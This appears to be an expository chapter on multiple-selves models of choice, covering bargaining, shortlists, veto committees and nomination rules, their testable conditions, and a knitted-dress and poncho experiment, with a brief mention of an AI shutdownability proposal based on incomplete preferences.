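When all three flats are available, the commuting self's favourite is A, which the school self ranks last. The school self's favourite is B, which the commuting self ranks second. The school self therefore chooses from this menu, and the tenant takes B, as under bargaining.

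The two models make different predictions about the dollar. The selfish self likes the whole dollar best, the fair-minded self likes 50 cents best, and each ranks the other's favourite last. Both favourites are therefore acceptable from the full menu, while 75 cents is not.

With three options, Borda ownership allows 21 of the 189 records, the same number as bargaining. The two models share 18 of these, and differ only when the selves have opposite rankings, which is how the other three records under Borda ownership arise.

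For larger menus, Bhardwaj and LiCalzi prove that a complete record must meet seven conditions. Three of them, pairwise consistency, efficiency and attraction, come from the bargaining model. If every pair among three options ties, exactly two must be acceptable when all three are available, and the one left out is *intermediate* between the others. The remaining conditions are as follows.

- If a menu has two acceptable options, an option that is intermediate between them is not acceptable.
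- If an intermediate option ties with a fourth option, it must also be intermediate between that option and one of the original two.
- Two acceptable options both stay acceptable if an option intermediate between them joins the menu. They also stay acceptable if two options join and each of the acceptable ones beats a different newcomer and ties with the other.

The choices reveal exactly as much about the selves' rankings as they do under bargaining, and the rankings can again be swapped within a block.

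### A compromise or somebody's favourite

A self that chooses alone from a menu always takes its favourite option, whereas bargaining selves may settle on one that neither ranks first. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) makes a similar point about random choice. A rule that picks only options that are best on some attribute cannot produce the compromise effect, because a compromise option is not best on any.

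This difference gives us a test only if we know something about the selves' rankings. If someone takes the whole dollar when the only alternative is 75 cents, but takes 75 cents from the full menu, a supporter of the simple rule can reply that the other self likes 75 cents best. That reply is much weaker in an experiment where the options differ only in price and quality, and one self is supposed to care about price and the other about quality. The middle option is neither the cheapest nor the best made, so neither self would choose it if it decided alone.

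Like some scoring rules, bargaining can explain the median voter with two selves, one ranking the candidates from left to right and the other from right to left. With five candidates, the lower of the two selves' scores is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for the candidates from left to right. The voter therefore chooses the median candidate, whose lower score is highest, although neither self ranks that candidate first. The same holds for any odd number of candidates.

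Single choices can sometimes separate the models even if we know nothing about the selves. Suppose a person chooses each of a, b and c over d in pairs, but chooses d from every menu of three that contains it. These choices refute the bargaining model, but Borda ownership can explain them with the rankings a-b-c-d and d-c-b-a. Every pair ties under these rankings, so the person may choose the other option over d each time. On every larger menu, each self ranks the other's favourite last, so both favourites are acceptable, and d is one of them whenever it is available.

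## Selves applied in a fixed order, and an experiment that tested them

Two selves can also share every decision, with one always acting first. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, call their version the *rational shortlist method*. A person first eliminates every option that is worse than another option on the menu by one criterion, then chooses among the rest by a second criterion. For example, a cautious investor might discard portfolios that are too risky compared with the others, then take the remaining one with the highest expected return.

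Each criterion could represent a different self, for example one prudent and one greedy. A criterion need not compare every pair of options. If the first criterion ranked them all, only the top-ranked option would remain, and the person would follow a single ranking. The second criterion therefore matters only if the first leaves some pairs unranked.

### A cycle from two criteria

In one of Manzini and Mariotti's examples, a commuter chooses among routes A, B and C. The commuter first eliminates any route that clearly has more traffic than another available route, then takes the shortest one left. C is the shortest route, followed by A and then B. B has less traffic than C, but the commuter cannot compare the traffic on A with that on B or C.

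| Open routes | Eliminated for traffic | Shortest route left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | None | A |
| B and C | C | B |
| A and C | None | C |
| A, B and C | C | A |

These choices are cyclic, although neither criterion contains a cycle. Renaming the routes gives the other five cyclic patterns, so shortlists can explain all six.

The order of the criteria has to stay the same on every menu. If it could change and both criteria ranked all the options, whichever criterion came first would decide alone. The model would then be equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' model with two rankings, which explains all 24 patterns for three options. With a fixed order, two criteria can still explain some choices that two selves taking turns cannot, such as those of the hotel guest who needed three owners.

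### The test for shortlists

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a shortlist can explain a complete record exactly when the record meets two conditions.

- *Expansion*: if a person takes the same option from each of two menus, they also take it from the two menus combined.
- *Weak WARP*: if a person takes x from {x, y} and also from some larger menu that contains y, they do not take y from any menu in between. (WARP stands for the weak axiom of revealed preference, which for choice functions is equivalent to IIA.)

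For example, suppose someone orders steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak, fish and many pizzas. Weak WARP implies that this person does not order fish from a menu of steak, fish and a few of those pizzas.

Shortlists meet both conditions. If a person chooses x from each of two menus, nothing on either menu eliminates x in the first round. Any option that survives the first round on the combined menu would also survive it on the smaller menu it came from, where it failed to beat x in the second round. So the person also chooses x from the combined menu.

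To see why Weak WARP holds, suppose a person chooses x from {x, y} and from a larger menu containing both. If the first criterion ranks x above y, then y is eliminated in the first round whenever x is available. Otherwise, the second criterion ranks x above y. Since nothing on the larger menu eliminates x in the first round, x also reaches the second round on every menu in between, so y cannot be chosen from those menus.

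Conversely, if a record meets both conditions, we can construct two criteria that explain it. Under the first criterion, a eliminates b if the person never takes b when a is available. The second criterion follows the person's choices from pairs. Suppose the person takes x from some menu, although z is also on it and beats x in a pair. We need to show that something on the menu eliminates z. If nothing did, then for every other option on the menu, the person would take z from some menu containing that option. By Expansion, they would take z from the menu that combines all of those. But they also take z from {x, z}, so by Weak WARP they could not have taken x from the original menu.

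The criteria we construct may differ from the ones the person uses. In the commuter's case, our first criterion also lets A eliminate B, because the commuter never takes B when A is open. In all 12 pairs of criteria that Akgün and Gerasimou list for a cycle like this one, B eliminates C in the first round, and the second criterion puts C above A. The commuter takes C when only A and C are open, so something must eliminate C before A can be chosen from the full menu, and only B could do so. *Inferring Rationales from Choice* works out in general what choices reveal about the two criteria.

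### Longer lists of criteria

The commuter might also care about the scenery. Manzini and Mariotti therefore allow any number of criteria, applied one after another in a fixed order. Even then, if a person chooses an option over each of the others on a menu when comparing them in pairs, they must also choose it from the full menu.

To prove this, let x be such an option and y any of its rivals. When only x and y are available, the first criterion that compares them settles the choice. The person takes x, so this criterion ranks x above y. A later criterion may rank y above x, but on the larger menu, if x is still there when the earlier criterion applies, y will be gone before the later one does. So no rival ever eliminates x, and each rival drops out no later than the round in which a criterion first compares it with x.

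Second-place and third-place choice are therefore impossible, because in both, one option is chosen from each of its two pairs but not from the full menu. That leaves six patterns that follow one ranking and six cyclic ones, the same 12 that Xu and Zhou's game trees permit.

The result also gives a test for larger sets of options. If the choices from pairs contain no cycle, they form a ranking, so every menu has an option that is chosen over each of the others in a pair, and someone who applies criteria in a fixed order must choose it. Such a person can therefore violate IIA only if their choices from pairs contain a cycle. Sen's tea-party guest violates IIA even though the guest's choices from pairs form a ranking, so the model can't explain the guest's choices, however many criteria we allow.

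Manzini and Mariotti designed the model to explain cycles, which they consider common. They cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) in which 64% of participants made at least one cycle among three options.

Using more than two criteria explains a few more records. Suppose the first criterion puts x above y, and y above both z and w. The second puts z above w, and w above x. The third puts x above z. The person takes x from {x, z} and from all four options. But they take z from {w, x, z}, because the second criterion eliminates both x, which it puts below w, and w, which it puts below z. These three choices violate Weak WARP, so no two criteria could explain them. Giarlotta and colleagues find that two criteria can explain 11 of the 864 patterns for four options, and that allowing any number of criteria raises this only to 15.

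### Eliminating whatever is worst

Shortlists rule out second-place choice because whether one option can eliminate another does not depend on what else is available. *Torn between want and should* (Borah and Garg, 2020) drops this restriction. In its model, a "should" self eliminates the worst option on the menu, and a "want" self then takes its favourite among the rest.

Suppose a dieter's should-self ranks no cola first, a small cola second and a large one third, while the want-self prefers a small cola to none. If the shop sells only small colas, the should-self eliminates the small cola and the dieter orders nothing. If it also sells large ones, the should-self eliminates the large cola instead, and the dieter orders a small one.

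The should-self decides every choice between two options, because eliminating the worse one leaves only the better one. When all three options are available, the want-self can choose either of the should-self's top two. The model therefore permits 12 of the 24 patterns, the same number as shortlists. Unlike shortlists, it rules out cycles but allows a person to choose, from all three options, the one that ranks second in the pairwise choices.

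Borah and Garg also let the should-self eliminate several options, and they use this version to explain an experiment by List (2007). When participants could share $5 with somebody else, 71% gave something, but only 35% did when they could also take a dollar from the other person. Borah and Garg suggest that a participant's should-self might rule out the two stingiest divisions in the first case, but only taking a dollar in the second.

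### Taking the best option one can justify

Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013), in *Rationalization*, describe a person who has to justify every choice. The person has one preference and several *rationales*, which are stories about why some options are better than others. They can justify an option if at least one rationale puts it above everything else on the menu, and they choose the option they like best among those they can justify.

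Suppose someone would most like to watch a film, then to work, and least of all to visit a relative in hospital. The person has two possible rationales. One is that the work is urgent, which puts work first. The other is that the work can wait, which puts the visit first, the film second and work last. If the choice is between the film and work, the second rationale justifies the film. If the visit is also an option, neither rationale puts the film first, so the person works, which they prefer to the visit.

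If a person can justify choosing an option from a menu, they can still justify it after other options are removed, because the same rationale still puts it first. This makes the theory testable. Suppose someone chooses y from a menu but switches to x when some of the other options are removed. They could still have justified y, so they must prefer x to y. Every violation of IIA therefore reveals a preference. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the theory explains a complete record of choices exactly when these revealed preferences contain no cycle. If we allow the person's preference to be cyclic, the choices need only satisfy Weak WARP. This looser version can explain everything that a shortlist can.

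With three options, the theory can explain all 24 patterns. Each violation of IIA reveals that the person prefers some other option to the one they chose from the full menu. The option chosen from the full menu is the less preferred one in each of these comparisons, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

With four options, the three choices that refute Bhardwaj and LiCalzi's monotone rule also refute this theory. Under the theory, someone who chooses x from {x, y}, y from {x, y, z} and x from {w, x, y, z} would have to prefer x to y and also y to x.

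Passing the test does not mean that we have found the person's true preference. Sen's tea-party guest passes only if we suppose that the guest prefers small slices. The guest takes the medium slice when all three are available, so some rationale justifies it there. The same rationale would justify it when only the medium and small slices are left, yet the guest then takes the small one. Cherepanov and colleagues make a similar point about someone who feels unable to take the most comfortable chair.

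In an experiment by Snyder and others (1979), participants could watch a film alone or next to a person in a wheelchair. They tended to sit with the other person when both places showed the same film, but alone when the films differed. The natural explanation is that they wanted to avoid the other person but needed an excuse.

Choices alone cannot establish this explanation. Suppose somebody prefers film 1 to film 2 when watching alone, but otherwise chooses like these participants, and watches film 2 alone when all three options are available. That person might also make these choices because they would most like to watch film 1 with the person in the wheelchair but cannot justify it when film 2 is available. To infer prejudice, we have to assume that watching film 1 with the person in the wheelchair would have been easy to justify.

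### An experiment with dresses and ponchos

Akgün and Gerasimou tested shortlists on data that Manzini had collected online from members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In one experiment, participants chose one dress from each of the 11 possible menus of four knitted dresses. In the other, they chose among five ponchos, but saw only the pairs, the menus of four and the full menu, which made up 16 of the 26 possible menus. Every participant received a knitting pattern, and some also received yarn.

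A single ranking explained the choices of 195 of the 277 people who chose dresses (70%) and 169 of the 336 who chose ponchos (50%). Random choices among four dresses would hardly ever fit a single ranking, so most people in the dress experiment were clearly choosing systematically.

Akgün and Gerasimou then tried to explain the choices of the other 82 and 167 people. They compared shortlists with two models in which the person has a single ranking but considers only some of the options. In the *limited attention* model, removing an unnoticed option does not change which others the person notices. In the *overwhelming choice* model, a person who considers an option on a large menu also considers it on every smaller menu that contains it. Cherepanov and colleagues point out that this model has the same formal structure as their theory when the preference is a ranking. The experiment therefore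 also tests their theory.

The table shows, for each model, the share of these remaining people whose choices it fitted exactly and the share of 10,000 simulated random records that it fitted. A criterion is *transitive* if, whenever it ranks x above y and y above z, it also ranks x above z.

| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
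| Shortlist, transitive criteria | 4.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Shortlist, any criteria | 4.9% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62.2% | 34.7% | 62.3% | 20.9% |
| Limited attention | 91.5% | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |

The shortlist model fitted the choices of only four people in the first experiment and 16 in the second. The simulations for dresses agree well with the exact counts by Giarlotta and colleagues, which give 1.3% for shortlists and 37.5% for limited attention.

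### Two ways to score a model

A model's *hit rate* is the share of people whose choices it explains. Akgün and Gerasimou compare the hit rate with the model's permissiveness using two scores from Selten (1991). One is the hit rate minus the permissiveness, and the other is the hit rate divided by the permissiveness.

| Model | Dresses: difference | Dresses: ratio | Ponchos: difference | Ponchos: ratio |
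| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortlist, transitive criteria | 0.04 | 6.3 | 0.09 | 56.1 |
| Shortlist, any criteria | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.09 | 31.9 |
| Overwhelming choice | 0.27 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| Limited attention | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

The difference puts limited attention first for dresses and overwhelming choice first for ponchos. The ratio puts shortlists with transitive criteria first for both.

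The scores disagree because the difference can never exceed the hit rate, so a model that explains 5% of people cannot score more than 0.05. The ratio can be very high even for a model that explains few people, provided it explains a much smaller share of random records. The difference is more useful for finding one model that fits most people who violate IIA, and the ratio for finding out whether anybody uses shortlists at all. If all 167 people in the ponchos experiment had chosen at random, we would expect a shortlist to fit about 0.5 people on average, but it fitted 16.

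### What the missing menus hide

Limited attention scores zero for ponchos because it fitted every record, including random ones. The ponchos experiment had more menus than the dresses experiment, but none with three ponchos. The model restricts how a person's attention can change when one unnoticed option is removed, so it connects a menu of four to a pair only through the menus of three in between. Akgün and Gerasimou's program applies this restriction only when the option is removed from a menu that the participants saw, so attention can change freely between an unseen menu of three and a pair.

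De Clippel and Rozen warn against tests that apply a theory only to the observed menus, and find this mistake in Manzini and Mariotti's condition for incomplete records. Limited attention does exclude some choices among the ponchos under de Clippel and Rozen's definition, which also accounts for the unobserved menus.

| Menu | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| All five ponchos | 1 |
| All except 2 | 5 |
| All except 3 | 2 |
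| All except 4 | 3 |
| All except 5 | 4 |
| 1 and any one other | 1 |

One of the five ponchos must be the person's least favourite. Someone who takes their least favourite from a menu cannot have noticed anything else there. Removing the other options would then make no difference, so they would take it from every smaller menu that contains it. But each of the five ponchos is chosen from a large menu and not from a smaller one that contains it, so no ranking fits these choices. The figure of 100% therefore overstates how permissive the model is.

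Missing menus weaken the test for shortlists too. Choosing the second-place poncho from a menu of three would refute every shortlist, but participants never chose from a menu of three. The test still has some power because, under any shortlist, an option that is chosen in all its pairs must also be chosen from the menus of four and five.

De Clippel and Rozen show which menus would help most in testing for shortlists. The test is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if the record includes every pair and every menu of three in which the choices from pairs form a cycle. When the record includes every pair, we can set the second criterion to match the choices from pairs. Whenever the person passes over x for an option that x beats in a pair, some other option on the menu must have eliminated x. That option cannot have been available on any occasion when the person chose x. We then check whether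 the eliminations can be assigned without forming a cycle. To do this, we look for an option that nothing has to eliminate, rank it at the top, and repeat the search with the rest.

An experimenter could therefore offer all the pairs first and then any menus of three that are cyclic. With five ponchos, there are at most five such menus.

The overwhelming choice model is easy to test, no matter which menus are missing from the data. De Clippel and Rozen prove that we only have to list the preferences that violations of IIA reveal and check them for cycles.

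More options would also make limited attention less permissive if we could observe a choice from every menu. Giarlotta and colleagues show that with 16 options, fewer than one in 100 million random records would fit the model. But each person would then have to make 65,519 choices to complete a record.

### Two criteria or one mistake?

When one pair of criteria fits a person's choices, many others usually do too. For the four people with exact fits in the dresses experiment, Akgün and Gerasimou found an average of 768 pairs each, or 24 if both criteria had to be transitive. They then discarded any pair if another made all the same comparisons and more, reasoning that fuller criteria are closer to a single ranking. This left 32 pairs for each person, or four with transitive criteria. For ponchos, the median number left was 512, or 20 with transitive criteria.

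A simpler explanation is that these people have one ranking and sometimes make mistakes. In the dresses experiment, 56 of the 82 people would fit a single ranking if we changed one of their 11 choices. In the ponchos experiment, about 80% of the 167 would fit one if we changed at most two of their 16 choices. Random choices would come this close less than 2.5% of the time. The closest ranking is usually unique, so we learn much more from this explanation about what the person prefers. Limited attention and overwhelming choice fail the same check for everyone, because they fit randomly generated choices too often.

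If we allow one mistake, adding a second criterion to a single ranking fits only one more person in the dresses experiment. With one changed choice, shortlists fit another 53 people, for a total of 57. But a single ranking is a special case of a shortlist, so these 57 must include all 56 people who were one choice away from a single ranking.

A shortlist can fit someone's choices exactly even when one of them was a mistake. Suppose someone ranks the dresses 1-2-3-4 but takes 4 by mistake when only 1 and 4 are available. A shortlist fits these choices exactly if 2 and 3 each eliminate 4 in the first round and the second criterion ranks the dresses 4-1-2-3.

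This person could make 17 different single mistakes. One of them, choosing 4 over 3, produces a different ranking. Of the other 16, two produce a record that fits a shortlist exactly. If all 16 were equally likely, we would expect about seven exact fits among 56 people who each made one mistake. There were four in total in the experiment, so the results give no reason to think anyone was using two criteria.

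Akgün and Gerasimou doubt that there is a definitive way to choose between models like these and a single ranking with mistakes. Offering people the same menus again would help, because someone who uses a shortlist should repeat the same cycle, while someone who made a mistake would probably not make the same one again.

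## Selves who can each veto a change or nominate an option

With a shortlist, one self eliminates options before another chooses. A person's selves could instead have equal powers: each can veto any change, or each can nominate its favourite option. Both rules exclude some patterns of choice, however many selves there are, but only if we record the right kind of choices.

### A committee that must agree to every swap

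In *Why Subagents?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2019) describes an agent with preferences about pizza. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. But it will not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth models this agent as a committee that must approve any change unanimously. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each blocks one of these trades.

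In Wentworth's version, a self approves any swap that leaves it no worse off. For simplicity, we can assume each self breaks ties in favour of more toppings. The agent then accepts a swap exactly when every self prefers the new option.

Such an agent's choice between pepperoni and mushroom depends on which one it already has, so we need to record swaps instead of choices from menus. Three options allow six swaps. The agent may accept or refuse each one, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible records.

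Accepted swaps must be transitive. If an agent swaps x for y and y for z, every self prefers y to x and z to y, and so prefers z to x. The agent must therefore also swap x for z. Accepted swaps also cannot form a cycle, because swapping x for y, y for z and z for x would require every self to have a circular ranking.

Three answers are therefore enough to refute the model. If a person swaps x for y and y for z but refuses to swap x for z, no committee of any size could make those choices. Wentworth calls preferences consistent if they contain no cycle, and these choices contain none. But he also counts an agent as preferring z to x whenever a chain of preferences leads from x to z, so his definition makes preferences transitive even if a person's actual swaps are not.

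Any record that meets both conditions fits some committee. For each refused swap of x for y, we need a self that prefers x to y and agrees to every accepted swap. We start with the preferences that the accepted swaps reveal and add a preference for x over y. This would create a circle only if accepted swaps led from x to y. By transitivity, the person would then have accepted the swap of x for y, but the person refused it. We can therefore extend these preferences to a full ranking. One such self for each refused swap makes up the committee. Marcone and Volpi (2026), in *Reverse mathematics and dimension of posets*, give a similar argument and trace it to Dushnik and Miller (1941).

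The model permits 19 of the 64 records for three options. With four options, it permits 219 of 4,096, or about 5%.

A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that the model's implications seem to come entirely from requiring unanimity, and Wentworth agreed that most of them come from how the subagents interact. In one of the commenter's examples, a self becomes weak once it has its favourite topping, so the same two selves now produce a cycle in which the agent swaps pepperoni for mushroom and back again.

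### One reluctant self

Someone who passes the test may still have only one self. Suppose a person finds swapping a nuisance and does it only for a gain of more than 1. If x is worth 0 to them, y is worth 0.6 and z is worth 1.2, they will swap x for z and refuse every other swap. A committee of selves who can each veto a swap could make the same choices.

Four options can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose somebody would swap a small mushroom pizza for a large one, and likewise for pepperoni, but refuses any swap between the two toppings. Two selves with vetoes can explain this if each prefers a different topping and considers size only when the toppings are the same.

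A single self who is reluctant to switch could not make these choices. The person will trade the small mushroom pizza for the large mushroom pizza but not for the large pepperoni one, so they must value the large mushroom pizza more. But they will trade the small pepperoni pizza only for the large pepperoni one, so they must value that one more. The contradiction remains even if the gain they require depends on what they are giving up.

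Such a self can produce every transitive, cycle-free record that lacks this four-option pattern. This follows from a theorem of Fishburn's, which *On dimension of posets excluding a standard example* (Hodor, Micek and Trotter, 2026) cites in a different form. An experimenter who wants evidence for several selves with vetoes should therefore look for this pattern.

### How many selves a record needs

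The smallest number of selves that explains a set of accepted swaps is its *order dimension*, a concept that Dushnik and Miller introduced. The dimension is one if the person accepts one of the two possible swaps between every pair of options. It is two if the person refuses every swap, because two selves with opposite rankings disagree about every swap.

According to *Planarity and dimension I* (2025), Hiraguchi showed that for four or more options the dimension is at most half the number of options. Two selves are therefore enough for up to five options, so no one could infer a third self from a record of swaps among five or fewer. For ten options, five selves are enough.

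Suppose the six options are the pizzas with one or two toppings chosen from mushroom, pepperoni and olive. A person swaps a one-topping pizza for any two-topping pizza that includes its topping, and refuses every other swap. Three selves who can each veto a swap explain this behavior.

| Self | Ranking, from best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| Mushroom | mushroom-pepperoni, mushroom-olive, mushroom, pepperoni-olive, pepperoni, olive |
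| Pepperoni | mushroom-pepperoni, pepperoni-olive, pepperoni, mushroom-olive, mushroom, olive |
| Olive | mushroom-olive, pepperoni-olive, olive, mushroom-pepperoni, mushroom, pepperoni |

Two selves are not enough. The person refuses to swap mushroom for pepperoni-olive, so some self must prefer mushroom. Likewise, some self must prefer pepperoni to mushroom-olive, and some self must prefer olive to mushroom-pepperoni. No self can hold two of these preferences. Every self ranks pepperoni-olive above pepperoni and mushroom-olive above mushroom, so a self that held the first two, for example, would have a circular ranking.

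With k toppings instead of three, there are 2k options: the pizzas with one topping and those with all but one. The same argument shows that the person needs k selves, so Hiraguchi's limit cannot be lower.

A record can also need many selves without containing the six-pizza pattern. Hodor and colleagues prove that, in records without the pattern, the number of selves needed for N options grows no faster than the cube root of N² times log N. They also construct such records where the number grows at least as fast as the cube root of N divided by log N. OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra found the proofs.

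Checking whether a record fits some committee is easy, because we only have to look at two or three options at a time. Finding the smallest committee is much harder. Felsner, Mustață and Pergel (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, report that fast algorithms can determine whether two selves are enough, but that Yannakakis proved the problem NP-complete for three or any larger fixed number. They show that the problem remains NP-complete for three selves even if no accepted swap can follow another, as with the six pizzas. With unrestricted switching between rankings, the problem is already NP-complete for two selves.

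### Options that include their own history

Wentworth also applies the model to preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states, and keeps splitting states this way until preferences between them no longer depend on the route.

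Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the traders are the selves. Even if prices and the market's total holdings are the same on two occasions, the market may accept different trades when the traders' shares of the wealth differ. He therefore counts the distribution of wealth as a hidden part of the state.

Splitting options by their history without limit makes the model untestable. The person who swaps x for y and y for z but refuses to swap x for z fits the model if "z after y" and "z straight from x" are different options, because a committee can also accept one and refuse the other. Even someone who swaps in a circle never returns to the same state, because their history is longer each time. To test the model, we have to decide in advance which differences in history matter.

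### Selves who make a deal

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that selves with vetoes can do better by making a deal. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

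Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be able to swap it for anchovy, or to have anchovy and be able to swap it for pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

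If the second situation were three times as likely as the first, this deal would leave David worse off. He could instead agree to give up his veto at random, only one time in three. They would then get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they used to get mushroom.

When both selves give up their vetoes, the pair swaps as if it ranked pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that selves can gain from a deal whenever they all prefer one option to another but disagree about how each of these compares with some third option. If there is no such third option, a single self with ties can explain the swaps, as long as it keeps what it has when indifferent. For example, a single self that ranks pepperoni and mushroom equally could explain the swaps of the agent in Wentworth's first post.

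With three options, such a self can explain 13 of the 19 records that the veto rule permits. In the other six, the person accepts exactly one swap. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, selves who can make binding deals will not keep producing those six records.

They present the argument as a sketch. It assumes that the selves agree about which offers are likely, and that they look ahead when they make the deal but not when they decide on each swap.

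Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. The agent looks ahead and rejects any plan whose outcome is worse than that of another available plan. Suppose it has mushroom and knows it can swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping mushroom is worse than ending up with pepperoni, so the agent takes the anchovy. It may then keep the anchovy or swap it for pepperoni, since it has no preference between them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never has to complete its preferences if no new options appear.

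Petersen was defending a proposal by Elliott Thornley, who wants to use gaps in an AI agent's preferences to make it willing to shut down when someone presses a button.

Petersen's agent trades mushroom for anchovy even though one of its selves prefers mushroom. So if agents can plan ahead, an accepted swap doesn't show that all the selves prefer the new option unless the agent expected no further offers.

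### When the person has to choose something

Another commenter asked what Wentworth's agent would do if it had neither pepperoni nor mushroom and had to pick one. Wentworth answered that the agent's preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on its internal structure. The same problem arises whenever a person chooses from a menu without already having one of the options.

We could fill the gap with a weaker rule, which forbids choosing an option only if every self prefers the same other option on the menu. But this rule has no testable implications. Two selves with opposite rankings never agree that one option is better than another, so the rule allows any choice function for any number of options, including all 24 patterns for three options. It is even more permissive than unrestricted switching, which can need nearly as many selves as there are options to explain a person's choices.

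The rule becomes testable again if the record lists every option the person would accept. Under this rule, an option is acceptable unless another option on the menu beats it in a pair, so the choices from pairs determine the choices from larger menus. With three options, the rule allows 19 of the 189 possible records.

### Every self nominates its favourite

Under a nomination rule, an option is acceptable if at least one self ranks it first among those available. The mother who accepts any film that one of her children likes best follows this rule. So does a person whose selfish self nominates keeping the whole dollar and whose fair-minded self nominates keeping 50 cents. Keeping 75 cents becomes acceptable only if one of the other two options is missing.

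Aizerman and Malishevski (1981) found the exact test for this model. Their theorem, as stated in *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart 2020), is that some set of rankings explains a complete record exactly when the record meets two conditions.

- *Contraction consistency*: an option that is acceptable on a menu is also acceptable on every smaller menu that contains it.
- *Aizerman's axiom*: removing only unacceptable options from a menu never makes another option acceptable.

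Contraction consistency holds for the same reason as in the endorsement model of Alcantud and colleagues, since an option loses no support when others are removed. Aizerman's axiom holds because every self's favourite on the original menu is acceptable. Removing only unacceptable options therefore leaves every favourite available, and each self nominates the same option as before.

To show that the two conditions are sufficient, we build suitable selves. We start with all the options, pick an acceptable one and put it at the top of a ranking. Then we pick an acceptable option from those that are left, put it second, and continue until every option is ranked. A self with this ranking nominates only acceptable options, because we picked its favourite on any menu from a set that contained the whole menu. The favourite was acceptable in that set, so by contraction consistency it is acceptable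 on the menu too.

Each acceptable option on a menu also needs a self that nominates it. Suppose x is acceptable on menu S. While building the ranking, we pick options outside S for as long as any of them is acceptable. Once none is, removing the unacceptable options that remain outside S would leave S. Since x is acceptable on S, Aizerman's axiom implies that it was already acceptable before the removal. We can therefore pick x next, ahead of everything else in S, and the resulting self nominates x from S. Repeating this for every acceptable option on every menu gives all the selves we need.

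The compromise effect can violate Aizerman's axiom. Suppose the options for dividing a dollar are 50 cents, 75 cents and the whole dollar. A person would accept either option from any pair, but only 75 cents from all three. Removing the whole dollar, which is unacceptable on the full menu, makes 50 cents acceptable. A model with nominating selves can't explain this, however many selves it has, but a model with two bargaining selves can.

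For three options, the nomination model permits 22 of the 189 records. But if the experimenter sees only one choice from each menu, the nomination model is equivalent to the model of unrestricted switching, because each choice then shows only that some self ranks the chosen option first.

Stewart mentions that Plott's condition of *path independence* is equivalent to these two together. Suppose an employer divides the applicants into two groups, keeps the acceptable ones from each, and then picks the acceptable ones from those. Under path independence, the result is the same as if the employer had considered all the applicants together.

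### Selves who cannot compare or who abstain

Stewart relaxes the assumption that each self has a ranking. A self may fail to compare some options, and its preferences need not be transitive as long as they contain no cycle. It nominates an option unless it prefers another option on the menu.

Selves of this kind can explain the compromise effect. Suppose one self prefers x to z and z to y, but has no preference between x and y. The other prefers x to y and y to z, but has no preference between x and z. When all three options are available, both selves nominate only x. When only two are available, each option gets at least one nomination, so both options are acceptable.

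Stewart proves that this model has two testable implications. The first is contraction consistency. The second is that if an option is the only acceptable one on one menu and is acceptable on another, it must be acceptable on the two combined. If someone would accept either x or y from {x, y}, only x from {x, z}, only y from {y, z} and only x from all three, their choices contradict the model, because the second implication requires y to be acceptable from all three.

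The endorsement model of Alcantud and colleagues explains even this record, because a self may endorse nothing. They mention Thomas Schelling, who once had a choice between two attractive encyclopedias and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one available. Suppose one self, like Schelling, endorses neither option from {y, z}. It also likes x better than z and has no preference between x and y, so it endorses both options from {x, y}. If a second self ranks x above y and y above z, the two selves' endorsements match the record.

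The same idea works for any record that satisfies contraction consistency. For each option, we find the largest menus on which the person accepts it. By contraction consistency, the person accepts the option on exactly those menus and the smaller menus inside them that contain it. We assign each self one of these largest menus for each option, and the self endorses the option on the menus inside it and no others. With enough selves to cover all the largest menus, at least one self endorses an option on a menu exactly when the person accepts it there.

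This table compares the three models for three options.

| What a self may do | Testable implications | Records permitted, out of 189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominate the top option in its ranking | Contraction consistency and Aizerman's axiom | 22 |
| Leave options uncompared | Contraction consistency and Stewart's condition on combined menus | 37 |
| Also endorse nothing | Contraction consistency only | 49 |

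The share of endorsements that an option needs does not affect the last model's test. For example, if one endorsement is enough, we can double the number of selves by adding selves who endorse everything. More than half of the selves then endorse an option exactly when at least one of the original selves does.

But the share of selves who must endorse an option affects how many selves are needed to explain a record of choices. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots* that if one endorsement is enough, a record with ten options never requires more than 126 selves, and some records require that many.

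A majority rule can need far fewer selves. Suppose a guest at a buffet accepts every dish, except that they reject plain rice if at least three of the five other dishes are available. Five selves can explain this under majority rule if each rejects rice only when a particular dish is available, with a different dish for each self. When two other dishes are available, three of the five selves still endorse rice, but when three are available, only two do.

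If one endorsement is enough, the guest needs ten selves, one for each pair of dishes that could accompany the rice. So if we somehow knew the guest had fewer than ten selves, we could conclude that one endorsement was not enough.

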